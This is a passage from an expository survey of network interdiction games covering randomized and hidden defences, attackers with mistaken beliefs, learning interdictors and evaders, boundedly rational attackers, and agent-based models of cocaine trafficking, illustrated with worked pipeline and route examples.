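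Nehme shows how to find such odds when every detector costs the same. The police need to choose only the probability that each crossing has a detector, and a small linear program finds the best values. A lottery can produce any set of probabilities that add up to the number of detectors, as long as none is above 1. Secrecy helps the police and also makes the problem easier to solve, since with visible detectors it is NP-complete even if the police can install them only along one country's border.

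The police could keep the draw secret by putting identical boxes at every checkpoint and real detectors in only some of them. Upgraded detectors that look just like the old ones would have the same effect. Nehme also models a mixed case in which the police first place some detectors openly, and then both sides play the hidden game with the rest.

### When the attacker draws lots

An attacker can also hide a choice from the operator. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* sets out the following order of moves:

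1. The interdictor commits to probabilities for each possible set of strikes.
2. The operator sees the probabilities and fixes a flow.
3. The interdictor draws the targets and strikes.

This differs from the basic flow model, in which the operator sees the damage before choosing a flow. Suppose ten small pipelines, each with capacity 1, bring oil into a hub, and two large ones, each with capacity 10, take it out. If the operator can respond to the attack, destroying a large pipeline does no harm because the other can carry everything. The best single strike is then on a small pipeline, which leaves 9 units. If the operator has to fix the flow in advance, the attacker can destroy either large pipeline with equal probability, and at most 5 units get through on average, however the operator divides the oil.

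If there are more small pipelines and each large one can still carry the whole flow, the ratio between the two results gets closer to 2. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* proves that the ratio cannot exceed 2 for one strike. In general, choosing targets at random can divide the remaining flow by at most the number of strikes plus one, and some networks come arbitrarily close to that limit.

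The gain could be large, but it can also be zero, as in the pipeline example. There, the operator can send 4 units through A1 and 2 each through A2 and A3, then 4 through each of B1 and B2. No single strike stops more than 4 of these 8 units, so at least 4 get through, the same as after a visible strike on A1.

The paper also proves that an interdictor who randomises the choice of target does as well, on average, as one who sees the operator's flow before striking. Randomising can therefore replace intelligence about where the oil is going. The gain depends entirely on the operator being unable to respond. That may be true of convoys already on the road, but a control room that can reopen valves within minutes is closer to the basic model.

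#### How hard it is to find the odds

The difficulty of the problem also depends on what the operator can do after the strike. If the operator can redirect oil within the amounts planned for each arc, a linear program finds the best odds in polynomial time for any fixed number of strikes. In the other version, the operator assigns the flow to complete paths, and a strike on any part of a path stops all the flow on it. This can reduce the expected flow by a factor of up to the number of strikes. With one strike, the two versions are the same.

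Du and Chandrasekaran had argued that the version with paths is NP-hard even with only two strikes, and the 2013 paper relied on their result. Disser and Matuschke later found a gap in the argument. Their finding was that it showed hardness for a more general problem, using networks that two strikes could cut completely, where the answer to the interdiction problem is zero. In 2025, Matuschke proved that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of strikes above one. If the number of strikes can vary, his results also imply that no mixed-integer program of manageable size can describe the problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

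Randomization makes the border problem easier because a smuggler passes only one detector, so the model needs only the probability that each crossing has one. The pipeline problem becomes harder because a path through the network can contain two targets, so the model has to assign probabilities to the combinations of targets that the attacker hits together.

That difficulty disappears if the interdictor pays for each strike and has no fixed limit. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* solves a simultaneous game of this kind, in which the operator also pays to transport the goods. Solving a minimum-cost flow problem gives the probability of striking each arc, and a second procedure constructs a probability distribution over groups of arcs that matches those probabilities. Both steps take polynomial time. The best attack may include several arcs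 on the same route, so the targets no longer have to form a single cut.

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) models a planner who chooses a route for a military vehicle while an adversary chooses which roads to attack, and neither sees the other's choice. When the adversary has a fixed budget and some roads cost more to attack than others, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard even if there is only one route, because the adversary still has to solve a knapsack problem.

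Useful answers can still be found despite the proof. Černý and colleagues start with a few routes and a few attacks and calculate the best probabilities for each side to choose among them. They then look for each side's best reply to the other's probabilities, add any better route or attack, and repeat. Finding the best route is a shortest-path problem, and finding the best attack is a knapsack problem, for which good software exists. Problems of realistic size took between a few seconds and a few minutes. In their tests, an adversary could do serious harm to a planner who always used the same route, even one chosen to withstand attacks. Underestimating the adversary's means also hurt the planner in some cases.

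In *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the defender first commits to probabilities of protecting different groups of nodes. The attacker sees how likely each node is to be protected, then attacks a group of nodes, disabling every link attached to an unprotected target. Finding the attacker's best reply is NP-hard even when these probabilities are known, but Wang and Wang give a polynomial-time method for choosing a defence that keeps the expected damage to at most twice the minimum.

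### Surprise at the Yuma border

Brown and colleagues compared visible and hidden defences in a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona. The Border Patrol moves first and spends its resources on checkpoints, sensors and patrols. A single infiltrator then takes the route with the lowest chance of detection.

| Security measures | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| No improvements | 0.04 |
| One checkpoint, one observation post, two road patrols, one helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, all visible | 0.07 |
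| The same, with a second checkpoint | 0.11 |
| One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | 0.6 |

Brown and colleagues say the absolute figures are of questionable value but the comparisons between them are plausible. The hidden measures use far fewer resources than the visible ones and seem more than five times as effective. However, the figure of 0.6 assumes that the infiltrator still takes the route that was best before the police set their trap. It corresponds to the 10 units that reach the city when the attacker expects no defence, so it measures the value of complete surprise.

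Brown and colleagues don't expect the surprise to last, because infiltrators will try many times and "eventually catch on to the ruse". They suggest that the police may then need the theory of two-person zero-sum games, which would mean placing the sensors and roadblocks at random. They don't calculate how often random placement would detect an infiltrator. If the infiltrator knew the odds and chose the best route, the probability of detection couldn't exceed 0.6 with the same equipment, because that is the most the equipment can achieve against someone who stays on the original route.

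The pipeline example shows how quickly a secret defence can lose its value. Suppose the defence is a team of guards who can move between attacks, and the owner repairs any damage before the next attack. A secret guard on A1 saves all 10 units the first time. If the attacker then knows about the guard and the owner never moves it, 5 units get through after each later attack. The average over $n$ attacks is $5+5/n$, compared with 6.47 if the owner draws a new position at random before each attack. Keeping the guard on A1 is therefore better only for up to three attacks.

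Elsewhere in the paper, Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can see everything. They cite a captured al Qaeda manual's claim that open sources provide at least 80% of the information needed about an enemy. Their own teams of military officers, using only public sources, often found everything required to plan a devastating attack. This is a good reason to treat a hardened substation as visible, since it stays in place for years and contractors, neighbours and public records may reveal it, but a weaker reason to treat a roadblock set up that night as visible.

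### Showing defences to deter attacks

So far, hiding a defence has never hurt the defender. Nehme gives a short proof that this is true in any zero-sum game. A player who sees the other's choice before replying does at least as well as one who has to choose first, and hiding the defence takes that advantage away from the attacker.

But a zero-sum pipeline model leaves out deterrence. Its attacker always strikes, because it loses nothing by striking and gains from any damage. If the owner displays the hardening on A1, the attacker moves to B1. In practice, strikes use up money and lives, and an attacker may give up if the likely damage is too small. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both sides can be better off without an attack.

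Suppose a strike is worthwhile to the attacker only if it makes the owner lose more than 5.5 units of oil. Striking an unguarded A1 is just worthwhile, because the owner loses 6 units, but striking B1 or B2 never is, because the owner loses only 5. Suppose also that guarding A1 for a day costs the owner the equivalent of 1 unit.

If neither side sees the other's choice, the owner can't deter every attack. If the attacker never struck, the owner would be tempted to save the cost of the guard, which would make striking worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the owner guards A1 on one day in 12 and the attacker strikes on one day in six. The owner loses 1 unit a day on average, whether it pays for the guard or takes a one-in-six chance of losing 6 units.

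Now suppose the owner publicly commits to guarding A1 on slightly more than one day in 12, chosen at random. The attacker then expects less than 5.5 units of damage from a strike, and so does not attack. The owner's average loss falls from 1 unit to just over 1/12 of a unit. The owner gains by announcing the odds, but must keep each day's draw secret.

Zhuang and Bier found this kind of first-mover advantage in a model of a defender who prepares for both terrorism and natural disasters. Nehme reports that their defender can do better by revealing the plan if the attacker has a single best reply to it. If the owner guarded A1 exactly one day in 12, the attacker would be indifferent between striking and staying at home, so the owner should guard it slightly more often.

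An announcement deters only attackers who believe it. An attacker can easily check that a visible guard is on A1 every day, but that guard costs the owner the full unit a day, as much as the owner loses on average when both sides choose in secret. Guarding A1 with a one in 12 chance each day costs much less, but an attacker might have to watch for months to confirm the odds.

Displaying the defences also has little value against an attacker who is determined to strike somewhere on the network. Against that attacker, the owner should keep the day's draw secret and publish the odds only for some other reason. The owner has good reason to publish the odds if the attacker might give up or turn to a target the owner doesn't have to protect.

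## What if one side is wrong about the network?

An attacker may see every defence and still be wrong about the network. In the route example, the three roads take 10, 12 and 15 hours. Suppose a smuggler new to the region can spot the police checkpoint, which still adds 4 hours, but believes the roads take 14, 9 and 12 hours. The police know both the true times and what the smuggler believes.

| Checkpoint on | Times the evader expects on Routes 1, 2 and 3 | The evader takes | True length of the trip | Trip of a well-informed evader |
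|---|---|---|---|---|
| no route | 14, 9, 12 | Route 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Route 1 | 18, 9, 12 | Route 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Route 2 | 14, 13, 12 | Route 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Route 3 | 14, 9, 16 | Route 2 | 12 | 10 |

The best place for the checkpoint is Route 1 if the evader is well informed, but this evader already avoids Route 1, so a checkpoint there would be wasted. The police should put it on Route 2 instead, which sends the evader onto Route 3, the slowest road.

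Putting the checkpoint on Route 2 is a gamble that the evader doesn't know the roads. If the evader does know them, the trip takes 10 hours, whereas a checkpoint on Route 1 would have forced a trip of 12. The Route 2 checkpoint makes the trip longer on average if the chance that the evader is mistaken is above 40%. The checkpoint on Route 1 is the safe choice, since every road then takes at least 12 hours, whatever the evader believes.

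The police also need a fairly accurate idea of the evader's beliefs. The plan for Route 2 works as long as their estimate of each of the evader's expected times is off by less than an hour. If their errors are larger, the evader might think Route 1 is the quickest and take it.

### Two different scores

Bailey and Bayrak (2008), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, studied this kind of game on general networks. Let $\hat c_k$ be the time that the evader believes it takes to cross arc $k$, and $c_k$ the true time. The interdictor's problem is

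$$\max_{x}\;\sum_k (c_k+d_kx_k)\,y_k\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k r_kx_k\le R,\qquad y\in\arg\min_{y'}\;\sum_k(\hat c_k+d_kx_k)\,y'_k.$$

The last condition means that $y$ is a route the evader believes is quickest. The evader minimises the expected time and the interdictor maximises the true time, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

A checkpoint can therefore help the evader. Suppose the evader expects Route 1 to take 11 hours instead of 14. With no checkpoint, the evader still takes Route 2 and needs 12 hours. A checkpoint on Route 2 makes the evader switch to Route 1, which actually takes 10 hours. In the ordinary model, adding a delay never shortens the trip.

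The method of merging the two players' problems also needs a change. The dual of the evader's problem gives the time the evader expects, which is 12 hours with the checkpoint on Route 2, when the police want to know that the trip really takes 15. One remedy is to keep both the route $y$ and the node labels $\pi$ in the program and to require

$$\sum_k(\hat c_k+d_kx_k)\,y_k=\pi_t.$$

The labels are subject to the same limits as before, but with the expected times. No route can then have an expected time below $\pi_t$, so only a route the evader thinks is quickest can satisfy the equation. The products $x_ky_k$ make the program nonlinear, but the modeller can replace each product with a new unknown $z_k$ and the limits $z_k\le x_k$, $z_k\le y_k$ and $z_k\ge x_k+y_k-1$. Bailey and Bayrak likewise converted a nonlinear mixed-integer program to a linear one.

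In their computational tests, the interdictor did better than in the model where both sides have the same information. The interdictor could not have done worse, because one who knows the evader's beliefs can always use the ordinary plan, and a mistaken evader never finds a shorter route than a well-informed one would. The size of the gain depends on how wrong the evader is and how well the interdictor knows the evader's errors.

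### When two routes tie

The evader's choice between two equally short routes makes no difference in the ordinary model, but it can make a large difference when the evader wrongly believes the routes are equal. Suppose there is a checkpoint on Route 2, and the evader expects Routes 1 and 3 to take 12 hours each. Route 1 actually takes 10 hours and Route 3 takes 15.

A modeller has to decide how the evader breaks the tie. Under the optimistic rule, the evader takes the route the interdictor would prefer, so the best checkpoint is on Route 2 and the predicted trip is 15 hours. Under the pessimistic rule, the same checkpoint gives a trip of 10 hours, and the best checkpoint is on Route 1 instead. The merged program above is optimistic because it chooses $y$ as well as $x$, so it picks whichever tied route gives the higher score. A cautious planner should therefore check the program's answer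 for ties and near-ties.

The same difficulty can arise without mistaken beliefs if the first player cares about which route the second player takes as well as its length. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, examines Yeh's earlier model, in which a defender delays an attacker and must also supply its own outposts by routes that avoid the attacker's path. In a small example, two attacker paths tie at a length of 10. Supplying an outpost costs 7 if the software returns one path and 9 if it returns the other. Yeh tried 60 random tie-breaking orders, and each cost came up 30 times.

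Yeh's remedy is to keep supplies off every arc that lies on any of the attacker's shortest paths. An arc lies on a shortest path if the distance from the origin to the arc, the arc's length and the distance from the arc to the destination add up to the shortest path length. This set of arcs doesn't depend on how the software breaks ties. On Yeh's usual test networks, tie-breaking changed the supply cost by up to 0.83 units but barely changed the model's overall score, because supply cost has a weight of only 0.001 in that score.

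### Borders, weak sensors and pipelines

*Securing a border under asymmetric information* applies the idea that the two sides perceive the network differently to radiation sensors at border crossings. The police probably judge these sensors more accurately than the smuggler does. The paper gives a tighter formulation, meaning that its relaxation is closer to the true answer.

In the earlier example with three crossings, visible detectors at North and South were the worst plan on average because both smugglers went to Middle. But suppose both wrongly believe that their chance of getting through at Middle is 0.1. They then choose crossings with detectors, and placing the detectors at North and South becomes the best plan, with an average chance of getting through of 0.2.

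The interdictor may doubt its own equipment. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (2022) models an evader who trusts the stated figures and an interdictor who guards against errors in them, including sensors that work less well than promised. In the route example with two checkpoints, the police should put them on Routes 1 and 2 if the stated figures are right. The evader then drives through the checkpoint on Route 1 and needs 14 hours, but would need only 11 if checkpoints really add just 1 hour. With the checkpoints on Routes 1 and 3, the evader takes Route 2 and needs 12 hours however weak the checkpoints are. The cautious plan relies on checkpoints that the evader will avoid, because even a weak checkpoint can divert an evader who believes it works.

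Suppose the attacker in the pipeline example has confused A1 with A2, and so believes that A2 carries 6 units and A1 carries 2. With one strike and nothing hardened, the attacker hits A2, and 8 units reach the city. If the owner hardens A2, an attacker who sees the hardening will switch to B1 or B2, and only 5 units will get through. If the owner hardens A1 instead, the attacker, still mistaken, will hit A2, and 8 units will still arrive. Hardening A1 is also the best choice against a well-informed attacker, so the owner doesn't have to guess what the attacker believes.

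With two strikes, the owner should still harden B1 or B2, because the attacker's map is right about those. The attacker then hits A2 and either A1 or A3, which look equally valuable. Two units get through if it picks A1, and six if it picks A3.

### An interdictor who learns from the evader

Many models assume that the interdictor has full information about the network. Holzmann argues that this assumption should be reconsidered when the interdictors are public bodies and the evaders are criminals. Smugglers may well know their own routes better than the police do.

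Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré (2016), in *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, let such an interdictor learn over many rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The interdictor blocks up to $k$ arcs, chosen from those it knows about. The blocks last for one round.
2. The evader, who knows the whole network and sees the blocks, takes the shortest route left.
3. The interdictor sees the route and learns the exact cost of every arc on it.

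In every round, the interdictor blocks the arcs whose loss would hurt the evader most if the network contained only the parts the interdictor knows about so far. Where it knows only a range for an arc's cost, it assumes the worst value for the evader.

Borrero and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, which is the total that the interdictor loses through not knowing the network at the start. If a fully informed interdictor could force a cost of $z^*$ in every round, and the evader's actual cost in round $t$ is $\ell_t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

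$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z^*-\ell_t).$$

Suppose the police in the route example follow the policy and can block two roads a round, but start without knowing any of the roads. A fully informed interdictor would block Routes 1 and 2 and force a 15-hour trip every time.

| Round | Routes the police know | Routes they block | The evader's trip | Regret in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | Route 1, 10 hours | 5 |
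| 2 | 1 | 1 | Route 2, 12 hours | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Route 3, 15 hours | 0 |
| 4 | all | 1 and 2 | Route 3, 15 hours | 0 |

The total regret is 8 hours, and it never grows after round 2. In round 4 the police can also be sure that they have found the best plan, because the evader's actual trip takes 15 hours, which matches the upper bound given by the routes known so far. The bound works as it does in Benders decomposition, except that a real opponent supplies the replies.

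Borrero and colleagues prove that an interdictor using a policy of this kind always finds a best plan after a finite number of rounds, recognises it as best, and keeps to it. No policy is best on every network consistent with the interdictor's initial knowledge. But for any policy that works differently, some policy of this kind does strictly better on at least one such network. This guarantee is modest because that network may not be the real one.

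#### An evader who hides routes

The evader in this model takes the shortest route each time, even though this shows the police what to block next. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) calls such an evader greedy and compares it with a strategic evader, who minimises the total cost over all rounds and knows that the interdictor follows the simple policy. For example, a smuggling ring that sends one courier each round is greedy if every courier takes the quickest road, and strategic if it coordinates its couriers.

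In the main example, the shortest route from town 1 to town 4 runs through towns 2 and 3 and costs 3. The routes 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 cost 4 each, and every other route costs $M$, where $M > 5$. There are two rounds, and the interdictor can block two arcs but knows nothing at first.

A greedy evader takes the shortest route and reveals its three arcs. The interdictor then blocks the first and the last. Each of the two routes of length 4 uses one of these arcs, so the second round adds $M$, for a total of $3+M$. A strategic evader takes one of the routes of length 4 in the first round and the other in the second. These routes share no arcs, so the total is 8. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, the greedy evader's total can exceed the strategic evader's by any amount.

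The size of this gap depends on how the interdictor breaks a tie. After the first round, the interdictor knows of only one route, and blocking any part of it looks equally good. Ketkov and Prokopyev assume that the interdictor breaks such ties in the way that hurts the evader most, as if it knew the whole network. If it had instead blocked the first two arcs of the shortest route, the greedy evader could have gone through town 3 at a cost of 4, and its total would have been 7, lower than the strategic evader's 8.

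A strategic evader may only delay the interdictor's success. When Ketkov and Prokopyev gave the interdictor some knowledge of this network at the start, the strategic evader's total loss was $M-5$ lower than a greedy evader's, no matter how many rounds they played. The strategic evader made one extra low-loss trip and then lost $M$ in every later round, as a greedy evader would.

Finding the evader's best plan is NP-hard, even with only two rounds and on networks where the interdictor's own problem is easy. Greedy play is the best plan, however, if there are two rounds, the interdictor can block only one arc, and the interdictor starts out knowing nothing about the network. Any route that is better for the evader than the greedy evader's second trip must use the blocked arc. An evader who started with one of those routes would also reveal that arc, and the interdictor would block it.

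For longer games, Ketkov and Prokopyev wrote a program that looks two rounds ahead and tries alternatives to the shortest route. They compared it with greedy play on random networks. The table shows the results over ten rounds on layered networks, averaged over ten batches of 50 networks.

| Arcs the interdictor can block | Looking ahead costs the evader less | Same cost | Looking ahead costs the evader more |
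|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 94.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 34.0% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 14.3% | 23.9% |

Looking ahead helps the evader more when the interdictor can block more arcs, because a greedy evader then has to reveal new routes faster. It can also hurt the evader, because a plan that is good for two rounds may be bad for ten. The results were similar when the interdictor's observations of arc costs could be wrong by up to 20%. These figures show how often each evader did better, but not by how much.

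Stronger police may therefore drive smugglers to plan ahead, which would make the simple policy work less well. Ketkov and Prokopyev's interdictor does not consider this possibility. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, study games where both sides reason about what each move reveals. One player knows the true state and the other knows only the odds of each possible state, and both randomize their moves in every round. Only the informed player's past moves reveal anything about the true state, so both players can ignore the uninformed player's past moves. This makes it much easier to calculate the best probabilities for choosing each move. One of their examples is a network interdiction game between an informed system administrator and an uninformed intruder.

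### An evader who learns from data

Evaders can also try to correct their mistakes. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies an evader who has records of past networks, including their true costs and related features, such as reconnaissance results. The evader trains a machine-learning model on these records and uses it to predict the costs of a new network. The interdictor knows the true costs and can reconstruct the evader's model, so the game is the same as Bailey and Bayrak's, except that $\hat c$ comes from the model.

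The usual way to train such a model is to minimise the squared error of its predictions. An alternative called decision-focused learning ignores the size of the errors and minimises the harm they do. If $y^*(c)$ is the shortest route for costs $c$, the quantity to minimise is

$$c\,y^*(\hat c)-c\,y^*(c),$$

which is the extra true cost of choosing a route with the predicted costs. This often leads to better decisions when a simple model can't predict every cost well. But it can leave the evader exposed to an interdictor, as three sets of estimates for the route example show:

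| Estimates for Routes 1, 2 and 3 | Trip with no checkpoint | Trip after the interdictor's best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 15 (correct) | 10 | 12 |
| 11.5, 11, 15 (small errors, wrong order) | 12 | 12 |
| 10, 20, 30 (large errors, right order) | 10 | 14 |

Decision-focused training treats the estimates in the last row as perfect because they lead to the right route when there is no checkpoint. Once the police put a checkpoint on Route 1, the evader should switch to Route 2, but stays on Route 1 because it believes Route 2 takes 20 hours. To choose well when a checkpoint delays one route, an evader needs to know how much longer the other route is, but the training teaches only which is shorter.

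Hartmann and Naghizadeh fix this by adding delays to the training examples. The evader's model must then learn the differences between routes in order to choose good ones on networks that an interdictor has already disturbed. It still doesn't need to learn the actual costs. In the route example, estimates of 20, 22 and 25 hours would work as well as the true times.

They tried placing the delays at random and placing them where a fully informed interdictor would. The second method requires solving an NP-hard problem for every training example. They tested both on a 25-node grid and on the road network of Anaheim, California, which has 416 nodes and 914 arcs. The interdictor could delay five arcs.

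The measure was the percentage by which the evader's route was longer than the best route available after the interdiction. The table shows the difference in this measure, in percentage points, between each kind of decision-focused training and ordinary training. A higher degree means a more complicated relation between features and costs, which is harder for the evader's model to learn.

| Network | Without delays in training | With random delays | With worst-case delays |
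|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, degree 3 | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| Grid, degree 8 | 13 worse | 3 better | 6 better |
| Anaheim, degree 10 | more than 5 worse | more than 5 worse | more than 5 worse |
| Anaheim, degree 12 | 100 better | 110 better | 150 better |

On the harder grid, every run of decision-focused training beat every run of ordinary training when there was no interdictor. Introducing the interdictor reversed that ranking, and adding delays to the training restored it.

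The Anaheim results are less consistent. At degree 10, the repaired methods still did worse than ordinary training. At degree 12, decision-focused training did much better than ordinary training even without the repair, though worst-case delays improved it further. Random delays helped less, probably because five random arcs out of 914 rarely include the ones that matter.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh conclude that their method restores the advantage of decision-focused learning. Their results support this for the harder grid but not for Anaheim at degree 10, and each result comes from only five simulations. The Anaheim road layout is real, but they generated its costs and delays artificially. They also assume that the evader sees every delay exactly before choosing a route, which they call restrictive.

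## Do real attackers behave as the models assume?

An attacker can have an accurate map, see every defence and still choose a poor target. Most interdiction models rule this out, because their attacker always finds the best attack, even when it is only slightly better than the next one. A modeller can relax this assumption by letting the attacker choose by lot, with better odds for more damaging attacks. If attack $a$ would cost the city $D_a$ units of flow a day, the attacker picks it with probability

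$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{kD_a}}{\sum_b e^{kD_b}}.$$

In what economists call the logit or quantal response model, an attack that does one more unit of damage than another is $e^k$ times as likely to be chosen. Here $k$ measures how reliably the attacker picks damaging attacks. If $k$ is 0, every attack is equally likely, and as $k$ grows, the attacker gets closer to always choosing the most damaging one.

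Suppose the attacker in the pipeline example strikes two different pipelines and can see which one the owner has hardened. The table shows how much oil reaches the city on average.

| $k$, per unit of flow | Chance of the attack on B1 and B2 if A1 is hardened | Average flow, A1 hardened | Average flow, B1 hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 4.71 | 4.52 |
| 0.18 | 24% | 4.24 | 4.23 |
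| 0.3 | 37% | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.21 | 2.45 |
| perfect attacker | 100% | 0 | 2 |

Hardening A1 is better if $k$ is below about 0.18, and hardening B1 is better if $k$ is above that. At that value, an extra unit of damage makes an attack only about 20% more likely, and the attacker finds the pair that stops all the oil about one time in four, compared with one in ten for someone who picks at random. So the attacker doesn't need much skill for B1 to be the right choice. An owner who wrongly hardens B1 against a clumsy attacker loses at most 0.3 units a day on average, while one who wrongly hardens A1 against a skilled attacker can lose about 2.2.

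The exact crossover is less reliable than this comparison, because in the logit model it depends on which attacks the modeller lists. If the attacker may also send both strikes at the same pipeline, there are five new options, all pointless if strikes never fail. A perfect attacker would ignore them, but the logit attacker sometimes chooses them, which raises the crossover to about 0.22.

An attacker's mistakes don't always change the best defence. In the route example, suppose the traveller sees the checkpoint and chooses among the three roads by the same rule, with shorter trips more likely. The best place for the checkpoint is then Route 1 for every value of $k$ above zero.

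### Mistakes on a large network

Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, apply the logit model to whole routes. The defender spreads limited protection at random over a set of critical nodes, and the adversary learns each node's chance of protection. The adversary then travels from an origin to a destination and may attack several critical nodes on the way. The probability that the adversary chooses a route is proportional to $e^{U/\mu}$, where $U$ is the route's total value to the adversary and $\mu$ corresponds to $1/k$.

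To predict the adversary's behaviour, the defender has to add up these terms over every route. If a traveller passes 20 junctions in a row and has two roads to choose from at each, there are already more than a million routes. Mai and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. Let $Z_s$ be the sum over all routes from node $s$ onward, and let $v_s$ be the value to the adversary of visiting $s$. Then

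$$Z_s=\sum_{s'}e^{v_s/\mu}Z_{s'},$$

where the sum covers the nodes one step beyond $s$, and $Z$ is 1 at the destination. This is a system of linear equations with one equation per node, so a computer can solve it quickly. The same calculation shows how a small change in protection would alter the defender's result.

Mai and colleagues prove that the defender's problem is NP-hard when the adversary makes no mistakes. When the adversary does make mistakes, the defender's expected reward can have several local peaks, so a program that improves the plan step by step may stop at one of the lower ones.

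They therefore also solve a simpler problem that counts only the routes with exactly one critical node. This problem has a single peak, so the step-by-step method finds the best plan for it. That plan's performance on the full problem depends on the weight of the ignored routes. If their total weight is at most a tenth of that of the counted routes, both overall and at each critical node, the plan earns at least 83% of the best possible reward minus 17% of a constant. The constant is the largest total reward the defender could collect over all the critical nodes, so the guarantee can be worthless on a network with many of them.

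Mai and colleagues tested their methods on random networks of 20 to 100 nodes, with 20 networks of each size. The direct method achieved between 94% and 99.99% of the value achieved by the method that starts from the simpler problem, and no run took more than five minutes. These networks were dense and four fifths of their nodes were critical, so most routes must have passed through several critical nodes, and the guarantee therefore has little bearing on these tests.

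The tests involved no people. They also didn't compare these plans with a plan designed against a perfect adversary, so they don't show how much a defender gains by allowing for mistakes. To use the model, a defender would need to estimate $\mu$ from the choices of real attackers.

### Attackers who want something else

Attackers may also choose well by their own standards but pursue a different goal from the one the model measures. For example, the owner of the pipelines might have good reason to believe that the attacker will always hit A1 and A2, perhaps because the attacker has a grievance against the company that runs them.

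| Pipeline hardened | Flow if the attacker hits A1 and A2 | Flow after the worst two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 0 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 |

Hardening B1 leaves 2 units whether or not the belief is right. Hardening A1 leaves 8 units if the belief is right, but none if it is wrong and the attacker is perfect. A1 is therefore better on average if the chance that the belief is right is above 25%. An owner who cares about the average can act on fairly weak intelligence about the attacker's aims, but an owner who must deliver 2 units every day should harden B1.

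Attackers without a grievance can also be predictable if they follow a rule of thumb, such as hitting whatever has the most connections. Brown and colleagues warn that a defence based on such a rule makes sense only if the system is very simple or the attacker plans with the same rule. Otherwise, the attacker may be "smarter than our heuristic".

In models where both sides care about the same damage, hardening another pipeline can never make the owner worse off, but it can when their aims differ. Suppose the attacker has one strike and wants publicity. A3 runs beside a busy road, so a strike there is worth 9 to the attacker. Strikes on the other pipelines are worth the flow they stop, which is 6 for A1. If the owner hardens nothing, the attacker hits A3 and 8 units still reach the city. If the owner hardens A3, the attacker hits A1 instead and only 4 units arrive, so the owner does better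 by leaving A3 unhardened.

The attacker's aims also matter when the defender can divide the budget freely, as in Powell's model. In the earlier two-site example, an undefended site suffers damage of 12, and each million dollars reduces this by 1 at the first site and by 2 at the second. A defender with 3 million can hold the damage to 10 at both. If the attacker values each unit of damage at the second site twice as highly, the defender can spend 2.9 million there and 0.1 million at the first site, which leaves damage of 6.2 at the second and 11.9 at the first. The attacker still prefers the second site, because 2 × 6.2 = 12.4 is more than 11.9, and does damage of 6.2 instead of 10. But if the attacker in fact values the two sites equally, the attack falls on the first site and does damage of 11.9.

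Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013), in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, give a general model for attackers with their own goals. Their attacker starts with certain capabilities and puts together a plan from possible actions, each of which has requirements, effects and a cost. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_{l}V^A_l s_l-\sum_a C_a n_a,$$

where $V^A_l$ is the attacker's value for goal $l$, $s_l$ is 1 if the plan achieves it, $C_a$ is the cost of action $a$, and $n_a$ is the number of times the plan uses that action. The defender puts different values on the same goals and pays for measures that block some of the actions.

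A computer can solve this with the same kind of exchange used to find the best hardening plan. The problem is PSPACE-complete even when each measure blocks only one action, so it is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems. Ties matter in principle because the two sides have different aims, but in Letchford and Vorobeychik's tests, whether the attacker broke ties for or against the defender made almost no difference.

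Supplying the attacker's values is harder for a real defender. Letchford and Vorobeychik's model can include several possible attackers with different goals and costs, but someone still has to list them and estimate how likely each one is. Letchford and Vorobeychik describe the values in their worked example as "somewhat arbitrary".

Brown and colleagues suggest that the standard model suits some opponents who aren't terrorists. They have modelled business competitors and dissatisfied labour unions as attackers, arguing that both try to do as much damage as they can. They compare the 2002 dispute that closed ports on the US west coast with the 2001 anthrax attacks that closed postal services in the east. The comparison is reasonable for the size of the damage, but a union usually wants a settlement. It may prefer a stoppage that it can end quickly to one that does the most harm, and a model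 that maximises damage leaves out that preference.

### How cocaine traffickers respond to interdiction

Evidence about real opponents is easier to find for smuggling than for attacks on infrastructure, because smugglers make many trips and the police record some of them. McSweeney (2020) reports in *Reliable drug war data* that a US government database has recorded all known cocaine shipments through Central America, the Caribbean, Mexico and the eastern Pacific for almost three decades. The database omits shipments that nobody noticed, so a route that no agency watches may look unused.

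Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, used this database to test a simulation called NarcoLogic. It is an agent-based model, meaning that many separate decision-makers follow simple rules and react to one another. The simulated traffickers don't see where the police are before they choose a route, and they don't solve an optimisation problem. They learn from their losses. The model covers six Central American countries in monthly steps up to 2014, and each month has four stages:

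1. Two competing trafficking organisations decide which local transport groups will receive shipments, and each group divides its cocaine among the next places along the way.
2. The police choose which links to watch, up to a limit of about 125 a month in the baseline version. They favour links where past seizures were large.
3. The police seize the whole of any shipment that uses a watched link.
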